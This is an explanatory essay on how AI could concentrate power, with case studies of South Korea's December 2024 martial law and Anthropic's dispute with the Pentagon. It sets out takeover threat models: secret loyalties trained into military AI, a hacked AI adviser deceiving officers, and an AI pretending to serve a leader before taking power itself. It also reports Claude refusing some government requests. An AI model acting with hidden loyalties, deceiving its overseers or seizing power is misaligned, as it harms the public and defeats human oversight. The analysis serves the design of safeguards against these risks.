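# How AI could concentrate power and lead to dystopia, and which routes could be blocked

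## What extreme power concentration means and how a route to it can be interrupted

Extreme power concentration is a situation in which one actor or a small group has enough power to disempower most people, who can neither contest nor reverse it. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) use the term for a possible future, since nothing today fits it. Power is already very unequal. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But over two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company's revenue reaches even 1% of world output. The worry is that AI could take over so much of the work of soldiers, officials and employees that a few people could rule without everyone else's cooperation.

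"Power" here means an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Stead and Hobbs adapt this definition from the sociologist Max Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, and set three conditions for extreme power concentration: AI must help an actor acquire power, the actor must use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the result must become entrenched, so that elections, revolt, rivals or succession can no longer undo it.

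Requiring all three conditions excludes many cases. A company that grows enormously rich by selling AI has acquired power but may not have disempowered anyone. A general who uses AI-controlled drones to take over a country, then loses it to a rival five years later, has disempowered millions without entrenching that power. Acquisition is the condition closest to being met, although power is still divided among several competing companies. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI.

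No single institution makes all the important decisions in the world, as 80,000 Hours points out, so someone who seized even a very powerful government might still be far from controlling the world. But the same chain of events can happen within one country, and most of the evidence comes from single countries.

A route is a chain of steps that leads from an AI capability to extreme power concentration or another dystopian outcome. For example, a head of state could follow a three-step route by having the army's AI systems trained to obey his or her personal orders, cancelling the next election, and relying on those systems to enforce the decision. A barrier is a law, institution, technical measure or economic fact that makes one of the steps less likely. A rule that military AI must refuse illegal orders would be a barrier at the training step, and a court that could still get its rulings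 enforced would be a barrier at the election step.

### What the end state could look like

People who worry about concentrated power fear different things, of which tyranny is the most familiar. Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours uses the example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. It gives two reasons to expect more rulers like them: people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and rulers who start out with good intentions face no consequences for abandoning them once their position is secure.

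Permanent surveillance could involve much less bloodshed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose their influence through many small steps, describes a state whose AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it puts any pressure on institutions. People there might live mostly undisturbed, but they would have lost the ability to organise and, with it, the means to change anything they disliked.

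The third outcome is material comfort without any political say. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined a United States that still holds elections. Biased AI systems, run by large technology companies, help the parties choose candidates who suit those companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the best handouts, and voters go along because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

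Whether that is a dystopia depends partly on whether political power matters in itself. Someone who values it only as protection against tyranny could accept a benevolent ruler who permanently guaranteed everyone's welfare. Hadshar also grants that a ruler with nothing to fear would have less reason to censor people or torture dissidents, since much repression serves to keep the ruler in place. But nobody could enforce the guarantee, so it would last only as long as the ruler wanted it to. Hadshar compares this to rich countries today, which let people in poor countries starve although preventing it would cost them little.

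The outcomes also call for different barriers. A generous income for everyone would prevent starvation and leave political disempowerment where it was.

### Why rulers have needed cooperation

Nearly all of these fears start from the premise that people trying to seize power illegitimately have, until now, needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply. When enough of them refused, the attempt became difficult or impossible. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, states this premise in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Because AI could do the work of the people who might refuse, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires and to withhold its help, even when the request comes from Anthropic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the effects of very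 rapid AI progress, also begins its account of power concentration with the fact that dictators depend on other people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how this dependence restrains a state. A government cannot antagonise its security forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because the forces can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. The wider population can also threaten revolt. Automating the police and army would weaken both restraints.

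The same point applies to the economy. Everyone has labour to sell, and nobody can confiscate it, which gives even poor people some leverage. Large projects need many workers, who have to be persuaded, or at least paid, to take part. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours. The owner of an AI workforce can expand it by copying, as fast as money and chips allow, without having to persuade anyone to do the work.

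The premise needs some qualification, because small groups have taken power without AI. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. Hadshar cites the scholar Singh, who treats coups as coordination games that plotters win if they can stop everyone else from coordinating against them. So plotters may need only a few people to act, as long as many others stay out of the way. This suggests that automation matters less during the coup itself than in the years afterwards, when somebody has to collect taxes, staff the ministries and police the streets.

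How concentrated power becomes also depends on how far automation goes. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time of the interview, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range. The forecast of extreme concentration assumes that AI can do most or all human work and that access to the best systems is unequal. If competition gave everyone equally good models, AI might leave the balance of power roughly unchanged or even make it more equal.

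### Three dynamics

Hadshar sorts the ways in which power could concentrate into power grabs, economic forces and interference with what people know.

A power grab is a deliberate attempt to take control of an institution by illegitimate means. In the military version, someone gains control of enough of an army's AI systems to stage a coup. A head of state might do this openly, by having the systems trained to obey that leader personally. A company executive might instead give them a secret loyalty, which makes an AI serve a particular actor without disclosing it. A foreign government might hack them. Hadshar acknowledges that mature democracies almost never suffer coups, so the forecast is that AI will break a very strong historical pattern.

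Economic forces could also concentrate power to an extreme degree without a coup. Governments currently have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and contented people work more productively, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, that reason would disappear, regardless of the constitution. Companies have a large financial incentive to automate labour, because about half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, goes to pay for human work. 80,000 Hours also considers whether a company or country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. The company or country would have to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading, which looks very unlikely for a company.

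Nearly everyone would lose from extreme concentration, including most of the people who are powerful today, so they would have reason to stop it. But Hadshar argues that they would first have to see it happening, and interference with what people know could prevent that. Companies and governments may hide what their systems can do. AI advisers may favour the companies that built them, and lobbyists could use AI to tailor a campaign to each legislator. Change might also come too fast for people to follow. Hadshar calls this interference the least studied of the dynamics and doubts that it could produce extreme concentration by itself.

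Hadshar worries most about these dynamics combining. Wealth buys political influence, control of a government brings control over information, and a confused public struggles to resist either. The experts she consulted disagree about which dynamic matters most.

### Deliberate and unintended concentration

Power can become concentrated through a deliberate power grab, but also without anyone aiming for it. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as institutions stop depending on them. A ministry automates to save money, an army to save its soldiers' lives, and a company because its competitors have done so. Each decision may be sensible. The process could end with no human in charge, or with the few people who still own or direct the AI systems holding the power that everyone else has lost.

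Many real cases would mix the two. An AI adviser might favour its maker because the maker trained it to, or because nobody thought about how the training would skew it. Deliberate concentration of power can also be gradual, as when an elected leader intentionally dismantles the courts over ten years.

Whether anyone intends to concentrate power matters mainly because it determines which barriers can work. Law-following AI, which is built to refuse illegal orders, is useful only if somebody gives one. Auditors can search a model for a secret loyalty that somebody put there. Neither safeguard helps much if power concentrates because many offices lawfully automate their work. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg similarly divide threats to human survival into harms that nobody foresaw, harms that people foresaw but didn't intend, and harms that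 people intended. They separate them because each kind gets past society's precautions in a different way.

### How to reason about blocking a route

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also divide a catastrophe into three phases, in which it starts, grows to a global scale, and then reaches everyone. People can stop it in any of these phases. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021), a commentary on their paper, expresses the total risk as the product of the probabilities of each phase, given that the earlier ones have happened. Halving any one of these probabilities halves the total risk. The same arithmetic applies to other outcomes that need several steps.

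Power concentration adds a complication, because different routes may share a final step. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a military power grab has a 0.2 chance of putting a small group in control, and economic dominance has a 0.1 chance of doing the same, independently. In either case the group's control then becomes entrenched with probability 0.4. The chance that both routes fail is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.28, and the chance of entrenched control is

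0.4 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.112.

Halving the chance of the military power grab, from 0.2 to 0.1, lowers the total from 0.112 to 0.076. Halving the chance of economic dominance lowers it only to 0.096. Halving the chance of entrenchment halves the total, to 0.056, because both routes pass through that step. Achieving the same reduction through the military route alone would require cutting the chance of the power grab by more than three quarters.

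This is a reason to examine entrenchment closely, but it leaves out how much effort each step takes to block. Entrenchment comes last, when the people who need to be stopped are already in control, and it may be by far the hardest step to influence. The best evidence on that is how past dictatorships ended. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest in every layer of defence. It is also doubtful that the routes are independent. If Hadshar is right that the dynamics feed one another, gaining power by one route makes the other more likely to succeed, and a barrier on one may protect against both.

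A worse problem is that people adapt. Suppose that halving the military route leads ambitious actors to try the economic one, whose probability doubles to 0.2. The total is then 0.4 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), which is 0.112 again, and the barrier has achieved nothing. (Some barriers also hand power directly to a different actor, which is a separate difficulty.)

Something like this switching may have happened to democracies since the Cold War. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, counts five self-coups in the 1990s, in which elected leaders suspended the constitutional limits on their own office. Between 2000 and 2013 only one democracy, Niger, had one. Self-coups have gradually given way to a slower method, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on them one by one through referendums, new laws and friendly courts. Military coups changed as well. The share of successful coups that came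 with a promise to hold elections and restore democracy rose from 35% before 1990 to 85% afterwards.

These figures are consistent with switching but don't prove it. Coups of all kinds became rarer, so part of the rise in the promissory share may just reflect the disappearance of the other kind. Bermeo judges the newer mix of methods easier to reverse than the old one, so a barrier that pushes people towards a slower and milder route can still be well worth having.

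### What the cases can test

Real events are needed to show how each step works, because invented numbers can only illustrate how the steps fit together. South Korea's failed martial law of December 2024 is evidence on whether soldiers will carry out a leader's orders, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is evidence on whether a supplier can limit a government's use of AI. China's use of facial recognition helps show whether surveillance can prevent protest. Some frontier models, the most capable of their time, are available only to selected users, which bears on how far one company or country could pull ahead. The ownership rules of OpenAI and Anthropic determine who could overrule the companies' leaders, and the chatbot Grok offers evidence on whether an owner's views can influence a widely used AI. Oil states come closest to having governments that do not need their citizens' labour.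 Australia's automated Robodebt welfare scheme caused harm that nobody intended, and the history of dictatorships bears on how power becomes entrenched. A single case can establish that a step is possible, or that a barrier held once and why, but it cannot supply a probability. Cases in which people did the work are also uncertain guides to a world in which machines do it. For example, the events in Seoul can show how much soldiers' reluctance matters, but not whether an automated force would be reluctant.

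## South Korea's martial law of December 2024: soldiers who can refuse

At 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. He accused the Democratic Party, which held a majority in the National Assembly, of anti-state activities and of collaborating with North Korean communists. His decree suspended political activity, including the Assembly's sessions, and restricted the press. It was the country's first declaration of martial law since the military dictatorship of Chun Doo-hwan in 1980. Yoon had to lift martial law six hours later because soldiers and police had failed to keep lawmakers from voting it down.

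### The night of 3 December

Yoon had been preparing for months. In March 2024 he reportedly told his defence minister, Shin Won-sik, and his intelligence chief that he meant to declare martial law soon, and both objected. By September he had moved Shin to another post and replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, whom he had known since high school. When opposition lawmakers asked Kim at his confirmation hearing whether he would recommend martial law, he called such talk out of date and asked whether they thought the military would even follow the order. Yoon also approved drone flights into North Korea, hoping to provoke an incident that would justify martial law. An appeals court sentenced him to 23 years in prison for the flights on 4 December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

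South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it, so the plan depended on keeping the Assembly from reaching 151 votes. The Special Warfare Command and the Capital Defense Command sent troops to the Assembly. Intelligence troops went to the National Election Commission to detain staff and seize computer servers. Park An-su, the army chief of staff, whom Yoon had just made martial law commander, issued a proclamation banning political activity and asked the police to close the Assembly. The police checked the proclamation and then shut everyone out, including lawmakers. Yoon told Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, to go into the chamber and carry the lawmakers out one by one. Lee passed the order down, but no one obeyed it.

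Lawmakers broke through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police, according to the Associated Press report *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026). Ahn Gwi-ryeong, an opposition spokesperson, tried to wrestle a rifle from a soldier. By 1:02 a.m., 190 lawmakers had reached the chamber, and they voted unanimously to lift martial law. The motion would have failed with forty fewer votes. After the vote, the troops began to leave, and Yoon and his cabinet lifted the decree at 4:30 a.m.

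The generals had not stopped him, and on 21 September 2026 a Seoul court convicted five senior commanders of taking part in an insurrection and sentenced them to between 9 and 18 years. According to *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (최, 2026), the judges counted in Lee's favour that he had told his troops to go unarmed and that no direct force followed. But they attributed the absence of force to field commanders and soldiers who performed their duties passively, and to citizens who resisted. They also gave Park credit for forbidding the special forces to use tasers and blank rounds.

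The people who mattered most seem to have been officers and soldiers well below the top, who did as little as they could without mutinying. The judges found that their slowness and the crowd's resistance gave the lawmakers time to get in and vote. But the judges made this finding while weighing Lee's sentence, so it is weaker evidence of how much each group contributed. Deliberate slowness is also hard to document, because it works best when it looks like ordinary confusion.

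### Removal and trials

Yoon survived a first impeachment vote on 7 December because his party boycotted it. A week later 204 members voted to impeach him, four more than the constitution requires. The vote suspended him from office, and the Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025. Its eight judges were unanimous, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*.

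In the meantime, a small loyal force had delayed Yoon's arrest for twelve days, even though the Assembly had impeached him and a court had issued a warrant. About 200 presidential personnel turned investigators back on 3 January 2025, and the investigators did not arrest him until 15 January. In July 2026 the Supreme Court finalised his seven-year sentence for obstructing the arrest and related offences (Hwang 2026, *Two years after martial law*).

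A Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026 on the main charge, leading an insurrection. He maintains that the decree was a legitimate use of presidential authority. Prosecutors have asked the appeals court for the death penalty, and Hwang gives 26 January 2027 as the date of its verdict.

On 19 November 2026, the Supreme Court held for the first time that the martial law amounted to insurrection, though the ruling does not settle Yoon's own guilt. The case was that of former prime minister Han Duck-soo, and the court overturned his 15-year sentence. It found him guilty of what he did after the declaration, such as pressing ministers to sign the decree, but not of what he did before it, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026). One justice called Yoon's actions a self-coup, according to 최's *대법, 12·3 계엄 첫 '내란행위' 판단* (2026).

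### Why units wait for one another

Singh's account of coups as coordination games helps to explain why slowness could be enough. Each unit tries to join the side that it expects to win, since the winners hand out the promotions and the losers go to prison. Suppose that backing a successful coup is worth 1 to an officer, backing a failed one costs 3, and staying out is worth 0. If the officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining pays when

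p − 3(1 − p) > 0,

which means when p is above 0.75. But p depends on what the other officers do, and they are all making the same calculation. If they all expect the coup to succeed they join, and it succeeds. If they all expect failure they stay away, and it fails. Plotters therefore try to create an impression that the matter is already settled, which is one reason why they have so often gone for the radio station first.

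A sitting president starts with an advantage in this game, because his orders arrive through the normal chain of command and most officers expect one another to obey. The vote at 1:02 a.m. probably destroyed that advantage. Every officer could see that the Assembly had lawfully cancelled martial law, and could assume that the others had seen it too. The trials have since made it more dangerous to support an attempt that fails. If the penalty for failure is 9 instead of 3, an officer needs to be 90% sure of success before joining.

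The number of people a coup needs also matters. If each commander complies with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the probability that ten commanders all comply is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If the coup needs only two commanders, the probability that both comply is 0.64.

In practice, commanders' decisions are not independent, because they watch one another, hear the same news and may owe their jobs to the same person. Suppose that three times out of four the coup looks likely to succeed, and each commander then complies with probability 0.95. The rest of the time it looks likely to fail, and each complies with probability 0.35, so most of them usually refuse. Any one commander still complies 80% of the time, but the chance that all ten comply is now about 0.45, roughly four times what it would be if they decided independently.

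Compliance was strongly correlated among the South Korean army's top commanders, partly because Yoon had chosen them. He had given senior posts to several former pupils of his high school, including Lee, and had replaced the minister who objected. The plan failed among the lower ranks, where no president can handpick every captain and sergeant.

### An army loyal to one person

AI could let a leader choose the loyalties of the whole force, down to the lowest rank. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI. If autonomous drones and robots fully replaced human soldiers, a head of state might need only the machines' obedience.

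Forethought gives several reasons why a democracy might build such a force. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable argument for demanding obedience. It is hard to specify what a machine should do when authorities disagree about the law, and officers may not want it to make that judgement. A war, or the threat of one, could also rush the decision. In one of the report's scenarios, designers with no bad intent train a military's robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first.

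The leader would not need to automate the whole army, since a few battalions can be enough if the others stay out of the way, and AI might help keep them out. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. This would serve the same purpose as the radio station in Singh's account, but far more effectively. Afterwards, AI workers could make strikes ineffective, and the ruler could replace even the allies who had helped.

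The report also describes routes that do not depend on open obedience to a leader, such as secret loyalties and exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

Replacing soldiers with copies of one model would also make their decisions less independent. Human commanders influence one another but still decide separately, whereas ten robot units that run the same model and receive the same order would act almost as one. If the model has a 0.8 chance of complying, the chance that all ten units comply is also about 0.8, and adding more units hardly lowers it. This could also help, since a model that reliably refuses would refuse everywhere.

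### How far Seoul supports the argument

As of late 2026, no country is publicly known to have a force that could do this. Forethought acknowledges that the danger depends on AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, and that military AI at that time followed instructions while human operators were responsible for its legality. Armies have bought very large numbers of drones since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but people still launch, supply and repair them. Yoon's plot included drones, and he needed the Drone Operations Command, whose chief also received a suspended prison sentence, to send them.

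To hold a parliament building, soldiers have to close gates, search corridors and lift struggling people out of their seats. Armies will probably automate this infantry work later than most of what they do. Other parts of Yoon's plan look easier to automate. He sent intelligence troops to seize the election commission's servers, but a capable hacking system might one day take the data remotely, without soldiers who could deliberately delay.

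Forethought attributes the rarity of coups in mature democracies to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If that is right, the rarity of coups so far is weak evidence that they would stay rare with an automated army, because automation would remove the reason they are rare. But I doubt that soldiers' loyalty is the only reason.

Leaders of rich democracies can usually expect a comfortable life after office, and their parties, courts and officials have much to lose from a coup. Automating the army would not change these incentives. But South Korea had been a democracy for 37 years when Yoon declared martial law, so a long democratic record does not rule out a coup attempt.

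A leader would also have to trust the machines. A general proves loyal or disloyal over a career, but nobody has seen how a model behaves in a real coup. Its engineers might have kept a way to switch it off, and a foreign government might have hacked it. Forethought adds that an AI might only pretend to share the leader's aims, help with the coup and then take power itself. Any of these risks might deter a cautious ruler. But a ruler could test a model in thousands of simulated coups, whereas sounding out generals risks exposure. People who attempt coups are also not always cautious. Yoon went ahead although his defence minister had publicly doubted that the army would obey.

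Much of the crowd's influence depended on soldiers who did not want to hurt people, and robots need not share that reluctance. The crowd could still have stood in the way of robots and forced Yoon to choose between giving up and open violence. The Assembly's vote legally required Yoon to lift martial law, but lawmakers had to enter the building to hold it. If obedient machines had sealed the building by 11 p.m., there would probably have been no vote that night. Yoon would still have needed officials, judges and taxpayers the next morning, so the machines might have stopped the vote without keeping him in power.

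### Barriers, and whether a leader could remove them

Anyone powerful enough to stage a coup may be powerful enough to remove the safeguards first. Forethought accepts that this could happen, but argues that a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own, and that other powerful people would resist losing safeguards that protect them. It also expects many people who might seize power to be opportunists, who would act only if they already had the means. Yoon fits this description poorly, since he pursued the idea of martial law for about nine months and replaced a minister who opposed it.

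**Law-following AI** would need developers to train models to refuse illegal orders, and legislatures or defence ministries to require it. But illegal orders can look lawful. South Korea's president has the power to declare martial law, and the police closed the Assembly after checking an official proclamation. A model might have accepted the order on the same basis. The Supreme Court ruled that the declaration and the closure were part of an insurrection 716 days later.

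The order to carry lawmakers out of the chamber was much easier to judge, so a few absolute prohibitions, such as never obstructing a legislature, would probably work better than a general instruction to obey the law. Forethought tentatively suggests prohibiting autonomous weapons from ever firing on a country's own citizens at home. That rule would not have been enough in Seoul, because Yoon only needed to keep lawmakers out of the chamber, which soldiers could do without firing.

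A leader could try to have the model retrained. That would take engineers and perhaps the supplier's help, and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon shows that a supplier's power to hold a government to its terms is in dispute. But retraining would be much quicker than replacing an officer corps, so inspectors who do not answer to the leader would need to check which model the army was running.

**Requiring several people to authorise an order** would restore some of the separate decisions that automation removes. Forethought suggests either having human officers each control a small group of machines, or letting large groups act only after several senior officials approve, possibly with a judge able to veto the order. South Korea already had a similar rule, which requires the president to put martial law to the cabinet. Yoon called 11 members to his office, and several of them testified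 that he simply informed them of his decision. The courts found that he had violated the rights of nine others, whom he called too late or not at all.

The rule failed because Yoon controlled who attended the cabinet meeting and because the troops could move without the cabinet's consent. A stronger version would let the legislature or the courts choose some of the approvers, and would make the machines unable to act without the approvers' codes. The choice of approvers matters a great deal, because three independent approvers who each say yes 80% of the time would all agree about half the time, while three loyalists who each say yes 98% of the time would all agree 94% of the time. Parliament would have to pass the law, and the armed forces would have to build the code requirement into their equipment. A leader could still declare an emergency or press for more obliging approvers, but the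 people whose consent the system required would see it happen.

An off-switch, which Forethought also recommends, would let people stop machines that were already moving. If ten people each held one, and each independently had a 0.2 probability of using it against a coup, the probability that at least one would do so is 0.89. This is the same as the probability that at least one of ten independent commanders would refuse to comply. Armies would have good reason to limit the number of switches, though, because an enemy could steal one.

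**Buying from several suppliers** gives less protection against this route. It helps if one company has hidden a loyalty in its product or left a flaw that hackers can exploit. But if the defence ministry orders every supplier to put the president's commands first, the army's robots will be equally obedient whichever company made them. Yoon drew on several army commands and the police, and their chiefs went along even though the forces were separate. Having several suppliers would help only if some of them refused the specification. Defence ministries would have to adopt the policy, and a leader could reverse it by steering contracts to one company, although that would take years and usually money that the legislature has to approve.

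**Keeping human soldiers in any unit that could act at home** would be the most direct way to preserve what worked in Seoul. Forethought floats a version in which only the human army could respond to a domestic uprising. A legislature could write the rule into law and into the defence budget. It would weaken the military relatively little, since most of the competition that pushes armies to automate is with foreign enemies. A leader could bring home machines built for use abroad, so the rule would also need technical limits on where they can operate. A leader could also repeal or ignore the rule, but moving robot units into the capital would be hard to hide. Human staffing would not be enough by itself. Human guards kept investigators away from Yoon in January 2025, so someone other than the president would need a say in who commands such units.

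## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who limits a government's use of AI

In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. The government then tried to cut the company off from all federal work. Two courts have since disagreed about how much of that was legal. The dispute tests whether a supplier can stop a government from using AI in ways the supplier considers dangerous.

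### From contract talks to a blacklist

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, apparently without complaint. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The usage policy contained both exclusions throughout this period.

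The trouble began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth turned the demand into a general rule. His memorandum told officials to put "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". (DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

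Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable", but set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied both that the company endangered national security and that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

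At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed formal designations under two statutes on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the draft contract.

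Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the designations. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

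On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

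### Why the two courts disagreed

The cases were brought under different laws. The law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges under section 4713, part of a 2018 act on supply-chain security, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, while Anthropic could bring its challenge under section 3252, an older and narrower military statute, before an ordinary trial judge.

Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that Congress had aimed it at covert attacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms. Section 4713 refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and covers the risk that they may "manipulate" a product as well as sabotage it. This broader wording helps the government, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the judges who applied section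 4713 also disagreed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic fitted the act's definition of a risk. At the hearing in May, Law&Crime reported, she had said that "for the life of me" she saw no evidence of malice.

The courts also focused on different facts. In a four-page risk assessment, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But Lin had evidence, which the government did not dispute, that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

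The D.C. Circuit's majority was more concerned about the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The judges feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, Defense News, 2026). Lin gave such refusals much less weight. She described one from 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

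Anthropic told both courts that the government had punished it for its speech. Under the test Lin applied, the company had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions, and the government then had to show that it would have done the same without them. Lin found that the government had not shown this. The Pentagon had accepted the exclusions for two years, and Michael complained in his assessment of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin was also judging the president's ban and the order to contractors, and the government conceded that no statute authorised that order. The measures went so far beyond the supposed danger that they looked to her like punishment.

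The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion. Its majority concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI. The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, while the majority found prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision sufficient.

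Both courts accepted that judges should defer to the government on national security. Lin still required the government to give some concrete reason to expect sabotage, and she found none. The majority thought the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision, and left it to the president and the secretary to balance the risks. In April the same three judges had weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict. Henderson took part in that order, so her later dissent was not a general objection to deference.

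Neither court decided which uses of AI the Pentagon may pursue. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it move to one. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would only protect the company from punishment. It would not prevent surveillance using another supplier's model.

### Who should decide

The government's best argument is accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But in its response to Lin's ruling, it argued that a company should not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". No commander would want to call a company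 for permission during an attack, but Michael said Anthropic had told him the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of the exclusions.

A company's right to refuse a government should also worry people who fear concentrated power. A company that can refuse to help with surveillance could also refuse to help defend an ally, perhaps for commercial reasons. If armies came to depend on two or three AI suppliers, that right would give a few unelected executives influence over war.

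Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is something its maker should know. An engine manufacturer can similarly refuse to certify an engine for a certain altitude without taking command of the air force. He objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that AI makes possible what existing law "was not written to address". If so, a promise to stay within the law offers little protection.

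Better models and more testing could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can do much of that testing itself. But a more reliable model makes the surveillance problem worse. The surveillance exclusion depends on a political judgement about how much a government should know about its citizens. A company has no special authority to make that judgement, but if legislators haven't made it either, an "any lawful use" clause leaves it to the officials who want the information.

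### How lawful data can become mass surveillance

American law restricts the government more when it demands data than when it buys data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's past location records from a phone company. But data brokers collect similar records from phone apps and sell them. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it had bought. It also said that it kept Americans' records separate and had allowed searches of them five times in two and a half years.

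Suppose a military intelligence agency wants to find out who is secretly meeting a foreign spy in a city of a million people. It buys a year of location records for every phone in the city. The records contain no names, but an AI system can find where each phone is at night, match the address to public property records and identify many of the phones' owners. It can then work out who meets whom, add browsing histories the agency has also bought, and write a profile of every resident.

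If a human analyst needed two hours for each profile, a million profiles would take 1,000 analysts one year, and any of them might object or talk to a journalist. If a model could write each profile for ten cents, the whole city would cost $100,000 (these numbers are invented). The agency has tapped no phones, has a legitimate purpose and, on its own reading of *Carpenter*, needs no warrant at any step. Yet it now has a file on everybody in the city, which most people would call mass surveillance.

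There are some legal limits. Courts could extend *Carpenter* to data that the government buys. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records that agencies may keep on how people use their right to free speech, but it has an exception for authorised law enforcement. The agency's own rules might also forbid searching the whole city at once, though the executive branch can change those rules without asking Congress. Anthropic's exclusion would have covered this case if the Pentagon had kept to it, whereas an "any lawful use" clause would allow it. (China's use of facial recognition is better evidence on what surveillance does to protest.)

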